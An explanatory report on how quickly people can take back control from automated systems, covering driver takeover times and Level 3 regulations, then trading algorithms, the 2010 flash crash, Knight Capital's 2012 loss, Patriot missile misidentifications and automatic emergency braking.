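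A longer warning is not always better, because drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. But preferences vary, and in one study older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time, for example by using a camera to see whether the driver is reading, and then add a buffer. This could help slow drivers, but only if the car correctly predicts that they will be slow.

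An adaptive time budget also depends on the car identifying the problem early enough. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) limits the idea to planned takeovers, such as those for the end of a motorway zone, roadworks or bad weather. If an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, the car cannot gain time by changing how it requests a takeover, so it has to handle the emergency itself.

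### When driving becomes steady again

Drivers often drive badly for a while after taking over. Gruden and colleagues measured this in 58 people who played a number puzzle on a phone while a simulated car drove them through a town. They received a takeover request five seconds before the automation stopped. Across 704 takeovers, drivers' eyes settled within about two seconds, their steering in about eight, and their speed in eight to ten. Their skin conductance, a sign of stress, had not settled when the measurements ended.

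Steering may take longer than eight seconds to recover. Gruden and colleagues called a measure stable once it no longer differed significantly from later measurements, but the last of these began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so their method could not have detected a recovery that took half a minute. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane. In three other experiments, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, and the average time they took ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds.

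Some drivers take much longer. In a study that Gruden and colleagues review, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

A driver's understanding of the traffic is harder to measure than their steering. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness, and divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver might see a lorry at once but take several seconds to realise that it is about to change lanes. In one experiment, drivers understood the situation best when they had 16 to 30 seconds of warning, far longer than most people take to touch the controls.

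Drivers who resume control quickly may not do so safely. In an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking, sharper steering and more wandering within the lane, according to a summary by NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory. These findings do not mean that drivers should respond slowly, because emergencies prompt quick responses and also make crashes more likely, whether or not responding quickly does any harm.

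Gruden and colleagues suggest that the time allowed for a takeover should include the time drivers need to steady their steering. Adding eight seconds of unsteady steering to a takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives almost eleven seconds, which is more than most experiments allow. That standard is reasonable for a planned handover, after which the driver may have to merge or follow a bend, but it is too strict for an emergency in which braking in a straight line would be enough, because drivers can brake long before their steering is steady.

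### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a crash without hurting anyone, but drivers know they are in no danger and may see less reason to hurry. On the other hand, participants know that something is going to happen and often get several attempts, which probably makes them faster than they would be on the road.

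Takeover times do not seem to vary much with how realistic the simulator is. The mean was 2.67 seconds in the simplest simulators, 2.84 in medium-quality ones, and 2.57 in moving simulators or real cars. However, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 papers in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found shorter times and fewer crashes with simple simulators. Those experiments also tended to have easier situations and no other task for the driver, so the equipment may not have been the cause. Only eight of the 36 papers reported the most important result, how many drivers crashed.

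Eriksson compared his simulator with the road by testing drivers in a real car with automation already on the market. He concluded that the simulator had relative validity, meaning that it reproduces the pattern of drivers' behaviour, though not necessarily the same number of seconds. This suggests that simulators are fairly reliable for showing that holding a phone delays drivers in resuming control, but less reliable for showing that the delay is exactly 1.33 seconds.

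Records from self-driving cars on public roads in California give much shorter times. Across 1,143 takeovers, the means for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This is less than half the average from experiments, but ordinary drivers may not take over as quickly, because these were test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble. The figure is more relevant to a diligent Level 2 driver than to a Level 3 driver whose attention is elsewhere.

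Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, studied unhurried takeovers in real traffic using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person discreetly does the work of the automation. Liang and colleagues cite this study among several in which most drivers responded fairly soon and a few took much longer, so very slow responses also occur outside simulators. The crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment show that drivers outside simulators sometimes fail to respond at all.

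### Why the slow drivers matter most

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Crashes come from the slowest takeovers, and the average gives little information about how long those take.

As an illustration, suppose that takeover times in some situation have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that they are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This gives the times themselves a long tail on the slow side, as in the real data. The bell curve for the logarithms has

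variance σ² = ln(1 + 1.5²/3²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.47

mean μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.99

and the share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is

1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z. For 7 seconds, z is about 2.03, and 2 percent of drivers are slower. The table also shows a second invented group with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Takeover time | Slower drivers, standard deviation 1.5 | Slower drivers, standard deviation 2.5 | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
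|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 20% | 22% | 144 m |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 6% | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 2% | 361 m |

The two groups look almost the same at 4 seconds, but the second has about eight times as many drivers who take longer than 10 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over, according to Liang, and UN rules use the same figure. Readers could not see this difference between the groups in a study that published only the mean.

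The share of very slow drivers also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the first group's times followed a normal distribution, fewer than one driver in 600,000 would take longer than 10 seconds, compared with about one in 370 under the lognormal distribution.

These shares still understate the danger when there is an obstacle in the lane. Suppose the first group gets a takeover request 7 seconds before the car would hit a stationary lorry at 130 km/h, and hard braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs about 81 metres to stop, so the driver must brake within 4.7 seconds of the request. About 11 percent of drivers would brake too late to stop, although only 2 percent take longer than 7 seconds to respond. Some of the 11 percent could steer round the lorry if the next lane were free.

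Conditions that increase the average takeover time also tend to make takeover times more variable. Across 397 sets of conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time. Holding a phone is therefore likely to do more harm than the average delay of 1.33 seconds suggests, because the slowest drivers are probably delayed by more than that.

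A group's standard deviation cannot show whether the same people are always slow or everyone is slow occasionally. A car maker might identify drivers who are always slow and give them more warning, but if everyone is slow occasionally, every driver is at risk. If each takeover is an independent draw from the first group's distribution, a driver who takes over 100 times has about a 24 percent chance of taking longer than 10 seconds at least once. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish how long every takeover took, which would help distinguish the two cases when the same people take over repeatedly.

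Takeover-time distributions like these may not apply to sleeping drivers. In the first group, only one takeover in 100,000 would take longer than about 20 seconds, but the man who fell asleep on a Chinese motorway in October did not respond to another driver's horn for about three minutes.

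## How driving rules turn response times into limits on duty

Regulators have to plan for drivers who, like that man, will not respond however long the car waits. The main international rules for Level 3 cars deal with this by leaving the driver the problems that can wait about ten seconds and giving the car the more urgent ones.

These rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and there is a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and now has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. At first it allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes on its own while bringing itself to a stop.

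### The takeover request

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car must issue one before an event it knows about in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. It must also issue one as soon as it detects a fault in its own equipment or an unexpected problem it cannot drive through, such as roadworks or bad weather.

The driver can also trigger a takeover request by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the seat belt, or appearing unable to take over. To count as available, the driver must have shown at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, moving the head deliberately or touching the controls. If the car detects fewer than two, it must warn the driver at once, and after 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover.

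The car keeps driving throughout the request, which the driver must be able to see and also hear or feel. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops immediately. Within four seconds, the request must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a tug of the brakes.

If the driver still doesn't take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Under the regulation, this manoeuvre "shall be started, earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", so a manufacturer can allow the driver longer. After a severe failure of the car or its automation, the car may begin to stop immediately.

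The car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², about half what it could do in an emergency. It has to stop in the safest place it can reach, which might be the hard shoulder or, for a car that can't change lanes, its current lane. The driver can still take over while it slows down.

For an event known in advance, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. If the car keeps its speed v for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the distance it needs is

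10v + v²/(2 × 4)

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, this comes to 361 + 163 = 524 metres. The car takes about 19 seconds to cover it.

By the same figures, if a driver fell asleep, the car would be stationary a little over a minute later, provided the manufacturer used the longest intervals allowed and the car began the stop promptly. The car might take 30 seconds to lose its last evidence that the driver was available, then warn for 15 seconds and request a takeover for ten. It would need another nine seconds to stop from 130 km/h.

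### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds may be too short for some drivers. In Eriksson's study, the slowest of the drivers reading a magazine took 21 seconds to resume control, although they were under no time pressure.

Regulators wrote the rules to allow for slow responses. The takeover request must leave enough time for a safe transition, and if the driver needs longer than ten seconds, the car slows down. This works well for drivers who respond late or not at all, because the result is an unplanned stop rather than a crash.

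The rules are less convincing for drivers who respond too soon. During a takeover request, the car may hand over control as soon as the driver holds the wheel and looks at the road or the mirrors. Most people can do both well before their steering is steady, and neither shows that they have understood the traffic. After handing over, the car is not allowed to switch to a lower level of automation that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It can correct the driver's steering for a while, gradually reducing this help, and its emergency braking stays on.

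Stopping can also be dangerous, especially in a live motorway lane, which is presumably why the regulation requires faster cars to be able to change lanes during the stop. China's industry ministry drafted a similar rule for Level 3 cars, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). If the driver ignored a takeover request, the car would have to be able to move somewhere it would not obstruct traffic before stopping.

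### When a crash is seconds away

If a lorry sheds its load just ahead, a driver cannot respond to a takeover request in time. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the car to handle any imminent collision itself, and defines a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it.

How early this happens depends on speed. A car approaching a stationary object at speed v reaches that point v²/(2 × 5) metres away, which leaves v/(2 × 5) seconds before impact if nobody brakes. That is 130 metres and 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h, and 28 metres and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h.

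At 130 km/h, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would first touch the controls about 0.9 seconds, or 32 metres, before impact. Hard braking from that speed takes about 81 metres, so even a driver who responded faster than average would probably hit the object unless there was room to steer round it.

So the car must brake as hard as necessary, up to its full capability, and may steer out of the way if that is at least as safe as braking. It can also delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may weaken or ignore any driver input that would itself cause an imminent collision, such as swerving towards another vehicle.

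### Which crashes the car must prevent

No car can avoid every collision, so regulators used a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to decide which ones a car should avoid. If the simulated driver would avoid the crash, regulators count it as preventable and expect the car to avoid it too. If not, the car may only be able to make the crash less severe.

An annex to the regulation describes two such drivers, as guidance. Both respond when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, or when the vehicle in front leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

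| | Emergency-braking driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 seconds | No separate allowance |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Gentle braking | None | Up to 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 seconds | 6 m/s² |

The emergency-braking driver starts to judge the risk when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because vehicles often wander by less than that. (For cut-ins, this driver's hardest braking rises to 0.85 g once the other vehicle is fully in front, which the example below ignores.)

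Suppose an automated car is doing 60 km/h when a car ahead in the next lane, doing a steady 40, begins to move across. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The emergency-braking driver would use up this much of it:

before braking: 5.56 × (0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 6.4 m

while the braking builds up: 5.56 × 0.6 − 0.46 ≈ 2.9 m

at full braking: 3.28²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 0.7 m

Braking reduces the distance closed by 0.46 metres as it builds to full strength, when the closing speed is still 3.28 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 10 metres in total, so this driver avoids the crash if the gap is 11 metres when the other car starts to leave its lane, but not if it is 9.

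For cut-ins, the regulation also has a binding rule for the car, which is stricter than the emergency-braking driver in this example. The rule applies at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must avoid the crash if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is then more than

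closing speed/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here that is 5.56/12 + 0.35, or 0.81 seconds. The table assumes that the other car gets 0.3 metres over the marking 0.75 seconds after it starts to leave its lane.

| Gap when the other car starts to leave its lane | Emergency-braking driver | Time to collision when the binding rule applies | Must the automated car avoid the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | Avoids it by about 1 m | 1.23 s | Yes |
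| 9 m | Hits it, closing at about 14 km/h | 0.87 s | Yes |
| 8 m | Hits it, closing at about 18 km/h | 0.69 s | No, but it must try to reduce the harm |

With a gap of 9 metres, the automated car has to do better than the simulated person. The annex says this will sometimes be possible. The binding formula allows the car only 0.35 seconds for delay, while the emergency-braking driver needs 1.15 seconds before starting to brake.

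Whether a crash counts as preventable also depends on the choice of simulated driver. With the 9-metre gap, the anticipating driver starts braking when 4.8 metres are left, and gentle braking needs only about 4.7, so the crash is just preventable by this standard. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found more generally that anticipation greatly reduces the number of crashes that count as unpreventable. The regulation's original models had assumed that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. When the researchers compared four models with real traffic data, the anticipating driver classified situations best. They had proposed that model themselves, so an independent comparison would be reassuring, but it raised the standard that manufacturers have to meet.

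Both simulated drivers are watching the road with a foot ready to brake. The person in a Level 3 car doesn't have to do either, so the regulation holds the car itself to the standard of an attentive driver. Someone looking at a screen would hit the other car in all three cases, because the gap in the example would close by 15 metres in the average takeover time.

### Level 2 drivers get no such time

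The UN rules for Level 2 cars, in Regulation 171, set no ten-second period because the driver never stops being responsible. UNECE reasons that only systems at Level 3 or above can manage every situation they are reasonably likely to meet, so only they may let the driver stop paying attention to the road. A Level 2 system may fail to recognise some conditions and might not follow every country's traffic rules. Under the regulation, the driver's continued involvement is meant to make up for such gaps.

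The rules let a Level 2 car that monitors the driver's eyes wait up to five seconds after they leave the road before giving its first warning. At 130 km/h the car travels 181 metres in that time, and a collision with a stationary object that moderate braking would have prevented can become unavoidable. A shorter limit would also trigger warnings for drivers who are only checking a mirror or the speedometer, and might annoy people enough to make them defeat the camera. But under the five-second limit, a driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds at a time could go a long way without a warning.

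The driver of the less capable Level 2 car therefore has the more demanding job. If a lorry sheds its load, the Level 3 driver can let the car respond for the first few seconds. The Level 2 driver has to brake or steer within those seconds, perhaps with help from automatic emergency braking. UNECE acknowledges the risk that drivers will become complacent, and may even come to think that a good system is self-driving.

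### What the law asks of the person in the seat

The UN regulations cover the approval of cars and leave the driver's legal duties to each country. Germany and Britain both let the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car look away from the road, but their rules differ on what that person should notice without being asked.

Under section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act, drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while the automation is driving. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car asks them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. A driver who kept reading after a tyre burst, for example, could be at fault even if the car had not asked them to take over.

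Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, from prosecution for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. The protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they haven't done so by the end of the time allowed. The Act doesn't set that time in seconds, but the time must be long enough for them to prepare to drive. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone in it watching the road in order to intervene. The government says it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

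British law fits the measurements better. Most drivers can respond to a loud, vibrating request within a set time, and the car stops if they don't. The German duty to notice obvious circumstances is easy to meet when a tyre bursts, because the driver can feel it. It is much harder to meet when the only sign of a problem is visible through the windscreen, because the same law allows the driver to look elsewhere. A court would have to decide how obvious a problem must be before a driver who is lawfully watching a film is expected to notice it.

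China may go further than either in shifting responsibility to the manufacturer. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that a draft revision of the country's Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is active. A manufacturer that blamed something other than the automation would have to prove it. The draft treats cars with only driver assistance as ordinary cars, so a Level 2 driver who fell asleep would still be responsible as the driver, but guidance from China's highest court in September lets crash victims claim from the manufacturer too if a defect contributed.

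### The rules adopted in 2026

China has adopted its first mandatory technical standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. It requires automation to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. If the driver fails to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, as under the UN rules. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A separate mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*.

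In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two new instruments, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

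Regulation 185 relies less than the lane-keeping rules on fixed pass-or-fail tests, and more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring cars after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives regulators more freedom to consider whether a particular takeover time suits a particular car, but it could also make the answer harder for outsiders to check.

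The new rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over when asked from systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, says that a system that needs a person must check that the person is ready before handing over, and must make the car safe if nobody responds. SAE International proposed that the guidance on the rules make clear that having a person available does not change where a car should stop. Under the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds of system would have to aim for a safe and legal place once they leave the conditions they were designed for.

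Few people have yet driven a car that gives them ten seconds to take over. Mercedes-Benz began selling Level 3 driving in Germany in 2022 and BMW in 2024, both as options on expensive saloons. BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h, while Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h. Cheng (2026) reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that the Chinese government had conditionally approved two Level 3 models by August 2026. Most people who supervise a car that steers itself still use Level 2 systems.

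## Decisions made faster than a person can respond

The rules for Level 3 cars leave the most urgent problems to the car because a driver would respond too late. Many automated systems act much faster than a car, and some trading programs compete over millionths of a second. A person may still be able to control a fast machine if the harm takes longer to happen than the person takes to respond, but there is a limit to how quickly anyone can respond.

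### The shortest possible response

Minimum response time is the shortest time in which a prepared person can perceive an event and act on it. The closest measurement is simple reaction time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65. A bull's eye appeared on a screen every one to two seconds, and people pressed a mouse button as soon as they saw it. They took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. The researchers estimated that detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds and moving the finger took most of the rest. Average response time rose by about half a millisecond per year of age.

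These people had just practised, had nothing else to do and knew exactly what was coming, but they still failed to press in time for about 3 percent of the targets.

A supervisor usually has to choose between several responses, which takes longer. In an 1885 experiment described in *Information Theory and Cognition*, Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the one that matched the numeral they saw. William Hick and Ray Hyman later found that response time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a relationship now called Hick's law. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the form in recent use, which with logarithms to base 2 is

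T = T₀ + a log₂ N

Here T is the average response time and N is the number of equally likely alternatives. T₀ covers sensing, moving and any minimum time for deciding, and a is the time added each time N doubles. If T₀ is 0.21 seconds and a is 0.15 (an illustrative value), choosing among eight responses takes 0.21 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.66 seconds, and choosing among sixteen takes 0.81 seconds.

Some researchers have found that the number of alternatives does not affect how quickly well-trained people respond, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. This finding offers little reassurance about supervisors of reliable systems, who hardly ever get to practise. Hick's law also assumes that people know all the alternatives and which response goes with each, so it cannot predict how long someone will take to respond to an unforeseen fault.

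Recognising an unexpected event takes longer than responding to an expected one. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), a study of stock prices, cites a figure of about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that her king is in checkmate, before she moves a hand. It adds that in many activities people need at least a second or so to notice such a cue and act. That matches the time drivers take to respond when traffic brakes unexpectedly.

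A person needs at least about 0.2 seconds to make a single prepared response, and about a second if they must first recognise what has happened. Neither figure includes finding the cause, which can take minutes or hours. Nobody can stop harm that is complete within a tenth of a second. If the harm takes several seconds or a few minutes, someone may have time to press a button but not to find out what is wrong. A machine may also act a thousand times a second while the damage builds up over most of an hour, which leaves people plenty of time to limit it. Financial markets have had all three kinds of failure, and exchanges keep unusually precise records.

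### Trades that nobody could stop

Johnson and colleagues searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, less than an eighth of a person's simple reaction time.

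Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The mix of large and small events also changed below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. In the version published a year later, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues describe a new kind of market behaviour that appears as people lose the ability to intervene.

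This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the data did not show who or what placed the orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events in the US stock market over several years and found that liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price, played the dominant role. Where liquidity is low, a price can jump whoever is trading. Whatever the cause, nobody can intervene in an event that lasts 25 milliseconds.

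Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races between fast trading firms. When new information changes what a share is worth, these firms compete to trade at the old price before whoever offered it can cancel. Ordinary market data include only the winner, so the study used 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. These messages also include the failed attempts, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so more than 20,000 could run one after another in the time a person takes to press a button.

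The average race is worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can change. But races account for about 20 percent of trading volume, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. People can still control these races by changing how the market works. Budish has long argued for collecting orders over a fraction of a second and matching them all at once, so that traders no longer profit from being a few microseconds faster. Regulators could take months to decide on such a rule, and the exchange's computers would then apply it to every trade.

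### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4 percent when they dropped another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated this flash crash together. Their account, as summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

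The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand. This time it used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the contracts and then began to resell them, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The price fell about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41. By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

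At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next three minutes the contract rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4 percent, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange.

The five-second pause stopped every program trading the contract at once, which interrupted the cycle of rising volume and faster selling, and it gave new buyers a moment to place orders. It probably did not work by giving people time to think, because five seconds is too short for anyone to understand a market crash. Prices might have turned at that point anyway, and one recovery is not enough evidence to tell. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after important news.

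Trading in individual shares went worse, even though people had more time. Many firms' programs had paused automatically so that staff could work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much risk their firm was carrying, and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

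The exchange's pause stopped all trading in the futures contract, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers from a market that was still trading. Each firm had a good reason to stop and check, but the combined effect of their pauses was to make the market worse.

### Longer pauses

Regulators responded with trading pauses long enough for people to react. Under a trial that began in 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute pause for US share-index futures if a contract moves more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight. The whole US stock market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent.

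A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, check their systems and talk to colleagues, but the evidence that trading pauses help markets is mixed. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, set up to review these halts, concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But nobody can know how the market would have behaved without them, and exchanges that operate the halts took part in the review. An SEC staff study of the system that replaced the 2010 trial for individual shares was less encouraging, since the data suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades.

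### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that ran for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.)

A few days earlier, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but had missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once these had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that made the function stop and did not retest it. The new software reused the setting that had once turned on the old function. When customers' orders with that setting reached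 the eighth server, it sent out smaller orders without stopping.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second, which was too fast for anyone to check them individually. But the loss grew by about $10 million a minute on average, slowly enough that a person could have prevented most of it.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so nobody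 could quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They had noticed the problem early and had plenty of time to act, but they spent it trying to understand the problem.

Knight's staff needed to know only that something was badly wrong to stop the system. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without guidance, that decision is hard to make on the spot, because disconnecting also delays customers' genuine orders, and whoever does it may be blamed for a false alarm. A rule agreed beforehand, such as disconnecting at some multiple of the account's limit, would remove much of the hesitation. The SEC also said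 Knight should have linked its limits to an automatic stop.

### What a trader can do with an alert

Under the European rules, a trader should get an alert within five seconds and be able to cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders at once. The table shows what Knight would have lost if it had stopped at various times, assuming the loss grew at a steady rate.

| Time until trading stops | Loss |
|---|---|
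| 5 seconds, when the alert arrives | $0.9 million |
| 15 seconds, if the trader cancels at once | $2.6 million |
| 10 minutes, if the trader looks for the cause first | $102 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $460 million |

A five-second alert is therefore very useful against a failure like Knight's, provided the trader is allowed to stop trading before investigating, but it comes too late for a price spike that lasts 25 milliseconds. Cancelling orders also does not reverse completed trades.

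For this reason, the European rules also require automatic checks before an order leaves the firm, including limits on the order's price, value and volume and on the number of messages the firm sends. Another control switches off a trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person can take as long as necessary because the system has already stopped.

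### The Patriot crews of 2003

Stopping first is a good rule only if stopping is safe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, could not assume that it was. On 23 March, an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had received no reply to its identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

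On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the fighter as a ballistic missile.

The crew who fired on the Tornado had nearly 300 times as long as the simple reaction time, but they had no good way to check the classification. More time would have helped them only if it had brought better information. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, which limited what they knew about other aircraft in the area. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. However, waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

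A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later called for more operator involvement and control, and for better identification of friendly aircraft. Without better identification, crews with more control might just have approved the same mistakes.

### Braking before the driver can

Automatic emergency braking works without a decision from the driver. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the car brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver has not responded.

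Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, and hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. It can stop in time if it starts braking at least 0.87 seconds before impact. A driver who looks up 1.5 seconds before impact and needs a second to respond will brake half a second before, and hit the vehicle at about 33 km/h. Automatic braking could wait until after the driver had looked up and still prevent the crash. (Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would have to start slightly earlier.)

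In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of American cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the back of other vehicles 27 percent less often than cars with neither system, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50 percent less often. People who choose such equipment may drive more carefully, but that is less likely to explain the difference between the two systems. Many drivers probably respond too late to a warning, or not at all.

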